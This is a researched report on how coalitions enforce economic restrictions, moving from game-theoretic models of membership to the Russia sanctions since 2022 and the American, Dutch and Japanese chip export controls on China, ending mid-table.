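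Results also depend on how researchers define success. Bapat and colleagues counted negotiated settlements as successes. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott judged about a third of their 115 cases successful, but the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of them. Datasets also differ in the kinds of disputes they cover. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, expanded TIES to 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat and 672 were purely about trade. Researchers may learn little about a long embargo on a military rival from a tariff threat in a trade dispute. They can also check the results against *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, whose third release covers 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022 and adds a variable that separates unilateral from multilateral sanctions.

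On present evidence, having an organisation that keeps members in contact predicts a coalition's success better than having many members does. Coalitions do not acquire such organisations at random, so the studies cannot show how much the organisations contribute to that success.

### How many will join

The sanctions data show who cooperated but not how many others would have gained by cooperating. The economist Scott Barrett's work on self-enforcing agreements addresses that question.

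Ten identical actors each decide whether to take part in a restriction. Taking part lowers an actor's own payoff by 2.5 and raises the payoff of each of the ten, itself included, by 1. Nobody would act alone, because a lone participant would lose 2.5 and gain only 1. If all ten took part, each would gain 10 and lose 2.5, a net gain of 7.5.

Suppose the actors first choose whether to join, and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group. A group of two would do nothing, because each member would give up 2.5 to gain 2, but a group of three would go ahead.

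| Members | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – |

None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to zero. A fourth actor already gains 3 by staying out and would gain only 1.5 by joining. If four had joined, any of them would do better by leaving, since the other three would carry on. So exactly three take part. Each of them gains 0.5, instead of the 7.5 it would gain if all ten took part, and the ten together gain 22.5 out of a possible 75.

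In the repeated game in the first section, patient members can try to prevent breaches by threatening to abandon the whole restriction after a single one. This threat is believable with three members, because if one left, the other two would be better off stopping. But with ten members, the remaining nine would still gain 6.5 each by continuing, so the tenth will not believe the threat.

In this model, high participation is a sign that there was little to gain. If taking part costs 6.5, seven actors join and achieve 70 per cent of the possible gain, but even full participation would bring each actor only 3.5. If it costs 1.1, only two join and the group achieves 20 per cent of the possible gain, although full participation would bring each actor 8.9.

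Real groups vary more than those in the example. The United States had far more at stake in CoCom than Norway did, and some restrictions achieve nothing until nearly all suppliers join. The example also leaves open which three actors will take part. Each would prefer to be one of the seven that stay out, so all ten may wait for others to join.

### Payments and penalties

An actor that joins an existing coalition loses 2.5 and gains 1, so it needs compensation of at least 1.5. Three founders together gain 3 from each new member, which is enough to cover this. If they recruit all seven outsiders, they pay 10.5 in total, or 3.5 each, which reduces each founder's gain from 7.5 to 4. Each recruit ends up with 9. All ten are better off than when only the three founders took part.

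This works only if the founders are firmly committed, because otherwise one of them could drop out and ask for payment as a recruit. A single founder with the same stake as the others could not afford the scheme, since it would gain 1 from each recruit and pay 1.5. But a lead state that valued each participant at 2 could pay the other nine a total of 13.5 and still be 4 better off than with no restriction. The United States was in a similar position in 1949, when the aid was large and the trade it might have put at risk was fairly small. The lead state has to pay more, however, when the target offers a premium to anyone who defects.

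A penalty of a little over 1.5 on every outsider has the same effect as a payment, while a smaller one changes nothing. With the larger penalty, each actor prefers to join no matter how many others have joined, so all ten take part.

Now suppose that each member refuses some business with outsiders, which lowers each outsider's payoff by 0.2 per member. With three members the penalty is 0.6, and the other seven stay out. With eight members it is 1.6, so the ninth joins, then the tenth, and nobody wants to leave. The same rule can sustain a small club or a complete one, depending on how many join at the start. A lead state may therefore need to pay only the first recruits, because the rest will then join to avoid the penalty.

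Penalties also harm those who impose them, and no American president ever cut off an ally's aid under the Battle Act. Penalties are most believable when they do little harm to the members imposing them or benefit those members, for example by reserving a valuable market or technology for those who take part.

### What outsiders do to a cartel

Outsiders in the ten-actor example only enjoy the benefit, but in a market they can also expand their sales, as economists who study price cartels have long recognised. Political scientists have begun to model sanctioning states in the same way, as firms competing for the target's market.

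In a hypothetical market, ten identical firms sell the same product. Each firm chooses its output based on what the others produce. The price falls steadily as total output rises, and every unit costs the same to make. Profits are scaled so that the ten firms could earn a total of 100 by acting together.

| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.3 |
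| 8 | 3.1 | 25 |
| 9 | 4.9 | 44.4 |
| 10 | 10 | – |

In a model with ten firms, members of a cartel of eight earn slightly less than they did under open competition. The two outsiders nearly triple their output, replacing two-thirds of what the cartel withholds, and at the higher price each earns eight times as much as a member. The cartel becomes worthwhile only if a ninth firm joins, but that firm would earn five times as much by staying out. Real outsiders may need years to build the capacity that outsiders in the model have immediately. Members of a security coalition may also accept a loss that members of a cartel would not.

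The 2006 review of cartel research by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow treats cheating by members and entry by outsiders as separate threats to a cartel. Each needs its own remedy. Members can deter cheating by comparing sales figures, as the grain exporters did, but this does not restrain a firm that never agreed to the limits. The cartel must bring that firm in, keep it out of the market, or accept that its restrictions will have less effect.

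### Does high compliance mean success?

Governments comply with most of their international agreements, and some scholars, known as the managerial school, concluded from this that enforcement matters little. They argue that breaches come mostly from unclear rules or from governments that lack the means to comply, so advice and technical help work better than punishment. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes are the best-known advocates of this view.

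George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance is often a sign of a shallow agreement. Governments choose what to sign, and without enforcement they tend to commit only to what they would have done anyway. In the ten-actor example, if taking part cost 0.9 instead of 2.5, each actor would take part even if no one else did, because it would gain 1. All ten would then comply with an agreement to take part, but it would not change what they did. Members gain more by breaking an agreement that requires more of them, so it needs stronger enforcement.

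Later data on a set of multilateral environmental agreements support this argument. Agreements that required deeper cooperation also tended to provide more enforcement, with a strong correlation of 0.74. This pattern in how governments design agreements doesn't show that the deep ones would have failed without enforcement, since governments that care most about a problem may ask for more of both.

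Drezner's work also gives the managerial school some support. If organisations hold coalitions together mainly by reassuring members, a demanding agreement may survive without formal punishment when members mainly worry that others are about to leave. Another reply is that a shallow agreement can be a first step, because members who meet regularly may learn to trust each other and accept stricter rules. The suppliers' groups developed partly this way, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its strictest rules only after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

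The nuclear testing halt of 1958 is harder for Downs and his co-authors to explain. It required a great deal of both sides and lasted 34 months without an enforcement body. But each government could resume testing if the other did, and that threat was a form of enforcement.

Measuring an agreement's depth requires estimating what members would have done without it. Such estimates are rare, but there is one for the grain embargo. American forecasts made beforehand imply that the other exporters' promise amounted to between 3 and 9 million tons. That range is wide, but it is more informative than a count of which exporters kept the promise.

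### Industry codes and outside audits

In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code for improving its safety and environmental record. They found that its members did not improve faster than other chemical companies.

The result counts against treating membership as evidence of better behaviour. However, a comparison of rates of improvement would miss any benefit the code brought to the whole industry, for example if outsiders copied it or if customers and regulators began to expect the same from everyone. The comparison also does not show whether the code failed to change its members or attracted companies that wanted its good name without the expense. There is a similar doubt about the DNA synthesis consortium, because its members also shipped the disguised influenza fragments.

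Some codes use outside auditors to deal with this problem. Suppose that membership brings a company business worth 3 a year and that following the code costs 2. A member that complies gains 1, while one that ignores the code gains 3. If an auditor catches half of the violators before the year's business comes in, and the association expels them, ignoring the code still brings 1.5 on average, more than compliance does. Compliance pays only if the auditor catches at least two-thirds of violators.

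The threat of expulsion also has to be credible. An association that depends on membership fees has a reason to keep a large company that fails its audit, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may prefer not to find violations. Even an honest auditor cannot make a code work if customers no longer trust it. If membership is worth only 1.5 a year, complying costs a company more than it brings in, and a company facing strict audits will leave.

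## Sanctions on Russia and the departure of foreign firms since 2022

In the studies of past sanctions, coalitions did better when an international organisation backed them. The governments that sanctioned Russia for invading Ukraine in February 2022 could not get the UN Security Council's backing, because Russia is a permanent member and can veto resolutions. It vetoed one condemning the invasion the day after the invasion began. The G7 (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy), the EU and partners such as Australia, Norway and Switzerland instead agreed on measures among themselves, and each put them into its own law.

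The coalition's first large measure was to stop Russia's central bank from using its foreign reserves. The United States, Canada, the European Commission and four European governments announced it on Saturday 26 February 2022, and the first bans were in force by Monday. Central banks keep most of their reserves as bonds and deposits in the countries that issue the currencies. If Washington had acted alone, Russia could have gone on spending its euros, pounds and yen. With Japan also taking part, Russia lost the use of about $300 billion, nearly half of its reserves. It kept its gold, which was in Russia, and its Chinese yuan. Other countries could hardly step in to replace the frozen reserves, because the money was in accounts governed by the coalition's own laws.

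Export controls needed more work because many countries make electronics. Officials from the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up a shared list of high-priority goods, based partly on components that Ukrainians had found in Russian missiles and drones. The list has covered 50 customs codes since February 2024, and many of the goods are ordinary chips, connectors and bearings. Customs officers, banks and exporters in any country can use it to identify suspicious shipments, though it has no legal force of its own.

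The United States also claimed control over many foreign goods made with American technology, but exempted countries that adopted equivalent controls, eventually more than 30. It had made a similar claim in the pipeline dispute of 1982, against European companies whose governments had not agreed to any restrictions. The exemption in 2022 gave governments a reason to pass matching laws, because their exporters could then deal only with their own country's licensing office.

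### One veto among 27

Once the EU's member states adopt a sanction, it binds all of them and their firms. But adoption requires unanimity, and most of the economic sanctions on Russia expire after six months unless every member agrees to renew them. A reluctant government can therefore bargain over each new package and each renewal.

A member state that threatens to veto EU sanctions usually gets an exemption. When the EU stopped buying most Russian oil, it let Hungary and Slovakia continue to receive theirs through the Druzhba pipeline. A veto can also delay a whole package. The Maritime Executive's *EU Breaks Deadlock on Russian Sanctions but Defers Maritime Services Ban* (2026) attributes the adoption of the 20th package in April 2026, after weeks of deadlock, partly to Viktor Orbán's defeat in the Hungarian election.

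Greece obtained its exemption in July 2026. The draft of the 21st package had threatened the income its shipping companies earn from carrying Russian liquefied natural gas to countries outside the EU. A deadline helped the Greek negotiators, because the EU's limit on the price of Russian crude would have risen automatically unless all 27 governments agreed to stop it. *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions*, in Hürriyet Daily News, describes ambassadors racing to meet the deadline and a "watered-down" result. According to Nikitas (2026), in *21ο πακέτο κυρώσεων κατά Ρωσίας*, the exemption covers only pre-war contracts and volumes no higher than those of 2025, and the members must agree unanimously again after a year.

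An exemption works as a side payment that costs the other members no money but weakens the restriction. In December 2025 the EU removed the largest item from this bargaining, about €210 billion of frozen Russian reserves. It used a treaty clause for economic emergencies, which requires only a qualified majority, to keep the reserves frozen without further renewals.

### Why the oil restriction is a price limit

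In June 2022 the EU decided to ban most imports of Russian oil and, after six months, to forbid its companies to insure or finance tankers carrying that oil anywhere in the world. American officials feared that a complete ban on services would take so much oil off the market that prices would soar, and that Russia might earn more despite selling less. They proposed an exception that would let Western companies continue to service Russian cargoes if the buyer paid no more than a fixed price.

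The G7, the EU and Australia set a price cap of $60 a barrel on Russian crude from 5 December 2022 and added caps for refined products two months later. They expected Russia to keep pumping, because its production costs were well below $60.

The cap relied on Western companies' strong position in shipping. A group of mutual insurers, most of them based in Europe, covers about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage against oil spills and other liabilities. Many ports will not admit a tanker without recognised cover. Greek shipowners also carried much of Russia's oil.

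Suppose a trader in Dubai buys 700,000 barrels of oil at a Russian port on the Baltic for an Indian refinery and charters a Greek tanker. The trader knows the price and keeps the invoice. The shipowner may never see the invoice, so it asks the trader for an attestation, a signed statement that the oil cost no more than the price cap. The insurer is further from the sale and relies on an attestation from the shipowner. A company that collected its attestation in good faith is safe from punishment even if the stated price turns out to be false.

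The price cap excludes freight and insurance, so a dishonest trader can charge $60 for the oil and hide the rest of the price in an inflated freight bill. At first, an insurer could also rely on a general promise of compliance covering a whole year. In December 2023 the coalition tightened the rules, requiring an attestation for each loading and letting service providers demand a breakdown of the other costs.

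| | Cargo sold at or below the cap | Cargo sold above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tankers from coalition countries | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Coalition insurance, finance, brokering and technical help | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Tankers and services from elsewhere | Allowed | Outside the ban, but the ship may be blacklisted |
| Delivery to an EU port | Forbidden, with few exceptions | Forbidden |

Permission to use Western ships and insurance under the oil price cap matters only if Russia wants it. Let P be the market price, C the cap and s the extra cost per barrel of doing without Western ships and insurance. Russia earns C on a compliant cargo and P − s on any other, so it complies only if C is larger than P − s. The most it can lose per barrel is therefore the smaller of P − C and s. With a market price of $70, a cap of $60 and an extra cost of $15, Russia complies and loses $10 per barrel.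 If it finds cheaper ships and s falls to $4, it stops using Western services and loses only $4.

### What the cap cost Russia

Russia's traders and their partners found ships by buying old tankers through obscure companies. They often changed the tankers' flags, and insured them in Russia or had no insurance that outsiders could verify. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) estimated that this shadow fleet carried 4.1 million barrels a day in June 2024, up from 2.4 million a year earlier, and that Russia had spent about $10 billion on it. Spread over one year's cargoes at the June 2024 rate, that is less than $7 a barrel. The ships last longer than a year, which lowers the figure, but crews and repairs add to it.

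The price of Russian oil fell sharply at first. In January 2023 Urals, the main Russian export blend, sold for about $50 a barrel, while Brent, the international benchmark, was above $80. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimated that the EU's import bans and the cap together cost Russia €34 billion in the first year, or 14 per cent of its oil export revenue.

The cap's share of that loss is uncertain. The economists Lutz Kilian, David Rapson and Burkhard Schipper attribute the discount mainly to the embargo, which forced Russia to ship oil from the Baltic all the way to India and gave Indian refiners more bargaining power. Tania Babina and colleagues found in customs records that oil from Russia's Pacific ports sold above $60 from the start. Enforcement was slow. Urals passed $60 in July 2023, but the United States did not punish any tanker owners for breaking the cap until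 October. Russia's budget revenue from oil and gas fell by 24 per cent in 2023, when world prices were also lower, and rose by about as much in 2024.

The EU began blacklisting individual ships in June 2024, starting with 27. A listed ship may not enter EU ports or use European services. gCaptain's *EU Targets Russian Shadow Fleet, Banks and Crypto* puts the total at 673 ships after the July 2026 package. That total depends on how actively the EU lists ships as well as on the size of the fleet. A blacklisted tanker can still sail to a port that ignores the list. Only 35 per cent of the oil Russia sold in early 2026 complied with the Western rules, according to analysts cited in Investor.bg's *ЕС свали тавана на руския петрол до 44 долара за барел*.

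### The cap moves, then stops

By 2025 oil had become cheaper, and the $60 cap no longer constrained Russia much. The EU lowered its cap to $47.60 in September and introduced a formula for later changes. According to Trud's *ЕС намали ценовия таван за руския петрол до 44,10 долара за барел*, the formula sets the cap 15 per cent below the average price of Urals over the previous 22 weeks. The cap therefore fell to $44.10 on 1 February 2026, which implies an average price of about $52. Britain adopted the same figure, but the United States did not, and the original G7 cap stayed at $60.

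Then, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. Under the formula, an average Urals price of, say, $90 would have raised the cap to $76.50. The EU suspended the formula, first for a few days and then until 15 July 2027. Interfax-Ukraine's *EU freezes Russian oil price cap adjustment for a year* quotes the EU as aiming to keep Russian profits "contained". But when oil prices are high, a low cap mostly gives Russian sellers a stronger reason to avoid European ships, so the restriction now depends more on the blacklist than on the cap.

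Some governments would rather return to the full ban on services that the cap replaced. The April 2026 package created a legal basis for such a ban, to be used in coordination with the G7. The ban was ready by November, but according to a *Politico* report relayed by Govorit Moskva, the shipping countries Greece, Malta and Cyprus would not let it pass. According to the same report, alumina, a raw material for aluminium, stayed off the list because of Ireland, where a producer's large deliveries to Russia had caused a scandal.

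### Washington and Europe part

For a while in late 2025, American sanctions were harsher than European ones. In October, President Trump imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. Dawn's *US lifts curbs on Russian oil giant’s German subsidiary* (2026) reports that the sanctions took effect on 21 November and led major buyers to seek other suppliers. In January, the price of Urals crude fell below $40 a barrel. Low world oil prices contributed to the fall, but buyers evidently feared American sanctions on the seller more than they had feared the price cap.

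The Iran war led the United States to reverse its policy on Russian oil. On 7 February 2026 the White House had lifted a 25 per cent penalty duty on Indian goods after India pledged to stop importing Russian crude. Four weeks later the Treasury issued a licence for India to buy Russian oil that was already at sea, and on 12 March it extended the licence to other countries. The Kyiv Independent's *What Trump's 'jackpot for Putin' move on Russian oil sanctions means* cites an estimate of 145 million barrels afloat. The licence lapsed in April, but the Treasury soon issued another for oil loaded by 17 April.

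Congress tried to increase the pressure on Russia with a law named after the late Senator Lindsey Graham, which Trump signed in mid-September. It provided for tariffs of up to 100 per cent on goods from the largest buyers of Russian crude or gas. It also let the president waive the penalties by telling Congress that a waiver served the national interest, much as the Battle Act had let presidents continue aid to allies that broke the embargo. Trump used this power on 16 October, before the measures had taken effect. Raufoglu reports in *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect* that the waiver covered nearly everything of substance in the law and drew criticism from both parties.

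A week earlier Trump had announced that he would lift sanctions on Russian exports in return for diesel. The National's *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027* (2026) lists the promised deliveries: 300,000 tonnes at once, 500,000 in November and a million soon after. American companies were reluctant to buy because they doubted whether the exemptions overrode a 2022 import ban, according to UNN's *A tanker carrying Russian diesel turned around off the U.S. coast*, which relays Bloomberg. A tanker with 300,000 barrels waited off New York for weeks, then left without a buyer. By 2 December the agreement was "dead in the water", according to The Irish Times' *Trump’s diesel deal with Putin collapses as last tanker turns away* (2026). Although a president could suspend the sanctions in a day, he could not assure importers that the next president or Congress would not punish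 them.

The EU meanwhile kept adding restrictions. On 16 November it sanctioned another 113 people and organisations, including nearly 50 banks and financial institutions. A week later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports*, the Commission proposed a 22nd package that would extend the EU's transaction ban to about 60 more banks, blacklist more than 70 ships and ban every tanker insured in Russia. Most of Russia's oil exports go outside Europe, however. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Grants Temporary Waiver to Allow India to Buy Russian Oil* (2026) gives a Russian minister's estimate that China and India buy around 80 per cent of them.

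### Goods through third countries

EU exports to Kyrgyzstan grew roughly tenfold between 2021 and 2023. Local demand in a country of about seven million people cannot explain this increase, and the goods included cars, machines and electronics that European firms could no longer send to Russia. Trade with Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates showed similar increases. Some of the goods that replaced direct exports to Russia were thus the coalition's own products, resold by traders in places such as Bishkek without the manufacturer's knowledge or with its tacit consent.

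KSE researchers and an international working group on sanctions measured how export controls had affected Russia's imports of the goods that matter most to its army. In the first ten months of 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion of these high-priority goods, only 10 per cent less than before the controls. Imports of a broader set of critical components were down by 29 per cent. China had become the main supplier. American officials said in April 2024 that China had supplied about 90 per cent of Russia's imported microelectronics in 2023 and nearly 70 per cent of its imported machine tools in the last quarter of that year.

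These figures are in dollars, so they don't show the full effect. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Russia paid for controlled goods from China rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while other buyers of the same goods paid 9 per cent more. At those prices, if Russia spends as much on imports as it did before, it gets little more than half as many goods.

Since June 2023, the EU has had the legal power to ban exports to a third country that passes goods to Russia. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens sanctions on Russia’s ‘shadow fleet,’energy trade loopholes* reports that the EU first used this power in April 2026, to stop sales of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan. Until then it had mostly blacklisted individual intermediaries, which a smuggler can replace by registering a new company.

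### Threatening the banks

A small trading company in Shenzhen with no American customers has little to fear from American sanctions, but its bank needs accounts at American banks to make payments in dollars. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order threatening to close these accounts to any foreign bank that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. This is a secondary sanction, which penalises an outsider for dealing with the target even if the deal has no connection with the United States. In June 2024 the Treasury broadened the definition of military industry to include most of the Russian companies and banks already under sanctions.

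The threat of punishment changed behaviour before the Treasury had punished any bank. Turkish exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024. China's exports of high-priority goods to Russia fell from a peak of more than $600 million in December 2023 to around $300 million a month in early 2024. Large Chinese banks began to delay or return payments from Russia, even for harmless goods, because checking each payment was expensive and losing access to dollars would have been disastrous.

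Trade partly recovered as Russian importers turned to small regional banks with no American business, middlemen who charged several per cent, barter and cryptocurrency. China's total exports to Russia were slightly higher in 2024 than in 2023. The middlemen's fees add to the cost of each shipment, as the shadow fleet does, and governments can raise them only by finding new payment channels faster than traders open them. The EU's package of July 2026 targeted a Kyrgyz bank, 14 crypto service providers in six countries, and companies tied to a cross-border payment network called A7.

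### Leaving without an order

Sanctions did not prohibit selling hamburgers, beer or yoghurt in Russia, but McDonald's closed its roughly 850 restaurants there in March 2022. Two months later it sold them to a local licensee, keeping an option to buy them back. Hundreds of other companies announced some kind of retreat in the same weeks, although they had not agreed to act together and most had no legal duty to do so.

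Within days of the invasion, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and his colleagues at Yale began publishing a list of foreign companies' announcements that they were leaving Russia or cutting back there. They later graded companies from A, for cutting ties completely, to F, for carrying on as before. By early 2023 they had counted over 1,000 companies that had curtailed their operations, which they called an exodus.

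Evenett and Pisani (2023), in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, looked for confirmed sales instead. When the invasion began, 1,404 companies based in the EU and the G7 owned 2,405 active subsidiaries in Russia. By late November 2022, only 120 of these companies, or 8.5 per cent, had divested at least one subsidiary. Later data from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) cover a longer period and companies from around the world.

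| Count | Companies covered | What counts as leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, early 2023 | Mostly large multinationals | Announced withdrawal, suspension or reduction | Over 1,000 companies |
| Evenett and Pisani, November 2022 | 1,404 from the EU and G7 | Confirmed divestment of at least one subsidiary | 120 companies (8.5%) |
| KSE, 2025 | More than 4,000 from all countries | Completed sale or liquidation | Roughly 500 companies (about 12%) |

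Whether the oil company BP has left Russia depends on the definition of leaving. Three days after the invasion, BP announced that it would give up its 19.75 per cent stake in Rosneft, and it wrote off more than $20 billion. But it could not find a permitted buyer, and years later it still legally owned the shares. BP was therefore immediately on lists of announced departures but is missing from counts of completed sales. Such counts also miss firms that shut their shops but kept the empty company, even though the closures affected Russian customers.

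The researchers also disagreed about the sample. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind exodus of Western companies* traces the dispute to an early version of the Swiss paper that claimed to reassess Yale's work. Yale's team objected that many of the 1,404 companies were Western only on paper. If so, the true share of Western firms that left would be higher than 8.5 per cent. But counting a company as having left after it sold one subsidiary may overstate the share, since it may have kept several others. The paper was also a preprint and had not been peer reviewed.

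Evenett and Pisani counted exits only nine months after the invasion, and sales take time, but a later count would probably have given a similar result. The University of St. Gallen (2023) noted that the rate had barely changed in the last quarter of 2022, and more than two years later KSE's figure was about 12 per cent. KSE's sample includes Chinese and Turkish firms, which were under little pressure to leave, so the rate for Western firms alone is probably higher. More than half of the companies on KSE's list were still doing business in Russia. Yale's number is a fair measure of how many firms reduced their activity, but not of how many gave up their Russian assets.

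### What moved firms, and what held them

Home governments, journalists, campaigners, employees and investors called on companies to leave Russia. Yale's list, which graded companies on their response, added to the pressure because newspapers printed the grades and executives called to have theirs improved. But a public promise was enough to earn a better grade, so the list rewarded companies more reliably for announcing an exit than for selling their Russian businesses. Sanctions also pushed out companies they did not cover by making it hard to import parts or send profits home.

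Departure rates varied by home country. According to Evenett and Pisani's figures in Oman Observer's *Only 8.5% of Western firms have left Russia*, fewer than 18 per cent of American subsidiaries had been completely divested, while 15 per cent of Japanese firms and 8.3 per cent of EU firms had left. The companies that left accounted for about 15 per cent of the workers employed by all the firms studied but only 6.5 per cent of their pre-tax profit in Russia, so firms with less profit at stake were apparently quicker to leave.

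Among the firms that stayed in Russia, drug makers pointed to patients and food companies to ordinary customers, and many worried about their staff or about handing a factory cheaply to someone close to the Kremlin. They also knew that other firms would take their place. Chinese brands' share of the Russian car market rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than half in 2023, after European, Japanese and Korean manufacturers had stopped production. Evenett and Pisani's *Ukraine war* describes the same doubt about South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s, when many people feared that too few companies would leave voluntarily.

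The Russian government made leaving more and more expensive. Owners from "unfriendly" countries need official permission to sell, and in July 2023 the state took control of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg. Danone was still looking for a buyer, and Carlsberg had signed an agreement to sell the month before. By late 2023 a foreign owner had to sell for at most half of the market value and give up 15 per cent of the market value to the Russian budget, so a business worth $100 million could bring its owner at most $35 million. In October 2024 the government raised the discount to 60 per cent and the payment to 35 per cent, which reduced that maximum to $5 million.

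## Limits on chip exports to China since 2022

Many of the chips Russia needed for its missiles were ordinary ones that traders could buy in dozens of countries. The chips used to train the most capable AI models are much harder to replace, because only a few companies can make them, the memory they need, or the machines used to produce them.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Each processor uses high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside it. Almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. ASML also leads in the previous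 generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with Nikon of Japan a distant second. Most of the tools that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

### Washington acts first

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the tools for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce such chips. The government had consulted its allies but acted alone at first. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this "a major diplomatic gamble". American companies bore the first costs. Lam Research, for example, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of sales in 2023.

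The United States could block sales of American chipmaking tools to China but not sales of foreign substitutes. A Chinese factory that could no longer buy an etching machine from Lam could turn to Tokyo Electron, which makes similar ones. Lithography machines came from the Netherlands and Japan, not the United States. The Dutch government was already keeping ASML's EUV machines out of China, but a factory can make fairly advanced chips with DUV machines by exposing each layer several times, which costs more.

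According to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*, the Dutch and the Japanese had the same worry about backfill, that foreign competitors would take their place if they left the Chinese market. An agreement among the Dutch, Japanese and American governments could ease this fear, because the companies best able to replace one another were mostly in those three countries.

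### An agreement that nobody published

Dutch and Japanese officials met President Biden's national security adviser in Washington on 27 January 2023. A White House spokesman declined to say whether there was a deal, according to Fortune (2023), and the three governments never published its terms. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted that the Netherlands and Japan would draft their own rules instead of adopting the American ones, and that the Dutch government's silence had worried ASML's investors.

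The agreement may have been less voluntary than it looked. In *US-Dutch ‘deal’ on export controls reeks of coercion*, an article in a Dutch trade publication, Van Gerven (2023) argued that the Netherlands had little choice because Washington could have imposed powerful measures of its own. CoCom's members had also cooperated partly because they depended on American technology.

| Government | Rules published | In force | Main coverage |
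|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 October 2022 | October 2022 | AI chips, tools and help from Americans, with China as the target |
| Japan | 23 May 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 23 types of tools, for all destinations |
| Netherlands | 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023 | Newer DUV machines and some other tools, for all destinations outside the EU |

Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules name China, so both governments can describe them as general security policy while still refusing licences for Chinese orders. Japanese companies need a licence for every destination, but can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* (2023).

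The Dutch rules came almost eleven months after the American ones, and ASML could still ship some of the restricted machines under licence until the end of 2023. Chinese companies used the time to stock up. Tech Wire Asia's *The Netherlands has started limiting chip gear exports to China* (2023) reports that Chinese imports of Dutch lithography machines rose by 64.8 per cent in the first seven months of 2023, to $2.58 billion. The Japanese figures are less clear. In June 2023, the last full month before Japan's rules took effect, China imported 41.6 per cent more Japanese chip-making equipment than in May but 10.5 per cent less than a year earlier, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2023).

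The rules also differed in scope. The Dutch decree left out some older DUV machines that Chinese factories could use for advanced chips. In October 2023 the United States applied its own law to those machines when they were bound for such factories. The Dutch government took over the licensing with a new measure, which Global Trade Alert dates to 6 September 2024.

### Machines already in China

A lithography machine needs spare parts and regular maintenance, so its maker still has some power over it after the sale. In October 2022 American toolmakers withdrew engineers from advanced Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, though its other engineers could continue. The United States has since pressed its partners to restrict servicing too.

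IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would come too late to stop that expansion. Without ASML's maintenance, however, Chinese factories would produce a growing share of faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that a complete servicing ban could reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, or nearly €5 billion a year at the 2025 level. Such a ban would also give customers a reason to learn to repair the machines themselves, and buyers elsewhere might wonder whether their own machines could lose support.

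### American law abroad

A country's export law normally covers goods that leave its territory. The American foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods made abroad, if they were made with specified American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was made with such technology. Since almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, the rule can apply to chips that never pass through the United States. In 2020 it forced TSMC to stop making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. In October 2022 the United States used it to bar foreign factories from making powerful AI chips for Chinese customers without an American licence.

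In December 2024 the United States applied the rule to more foreign chip-making tools and began to control high-bandwidth memory, including memory made in South Korea. It exempted tools from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments had their own controls or could be expected to adopt them. Companies in those countries needed no American licence, as in the controls on Russia.

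Suppose a country's toolmakers earn 10 a year from Chinese sales that Washington wants to stop. If their government refuses to join the restrictions, Washington applies its own rule with probability p, and the companies lose the sales and spend 3 on American licensing. Refusing is therefore worth 10(1 − p) − 3p, or 10 − 13p. Joining is worth 0, because the country gives up the sales but is exempt from the licensing costs. So the government should join if p is above about 0.77, or above about 0.92 if China imposes a punishment costing 2 only on those who join.

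Without the exemption, a government that joined would still risk the licensing costs. Joining would then be worth −3p, which is never better than refusing, even if the United States is certain to carry out its threat. The threat therefore works only if joining brings the exemption and partners believe that Washington will follow through.

### Which chips China may buy

The first American limits on chips were easy to get around legally. Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions of its chips that fell below the limits. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the US Commerce Department found that these versions offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The department tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20.

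| Date | American policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
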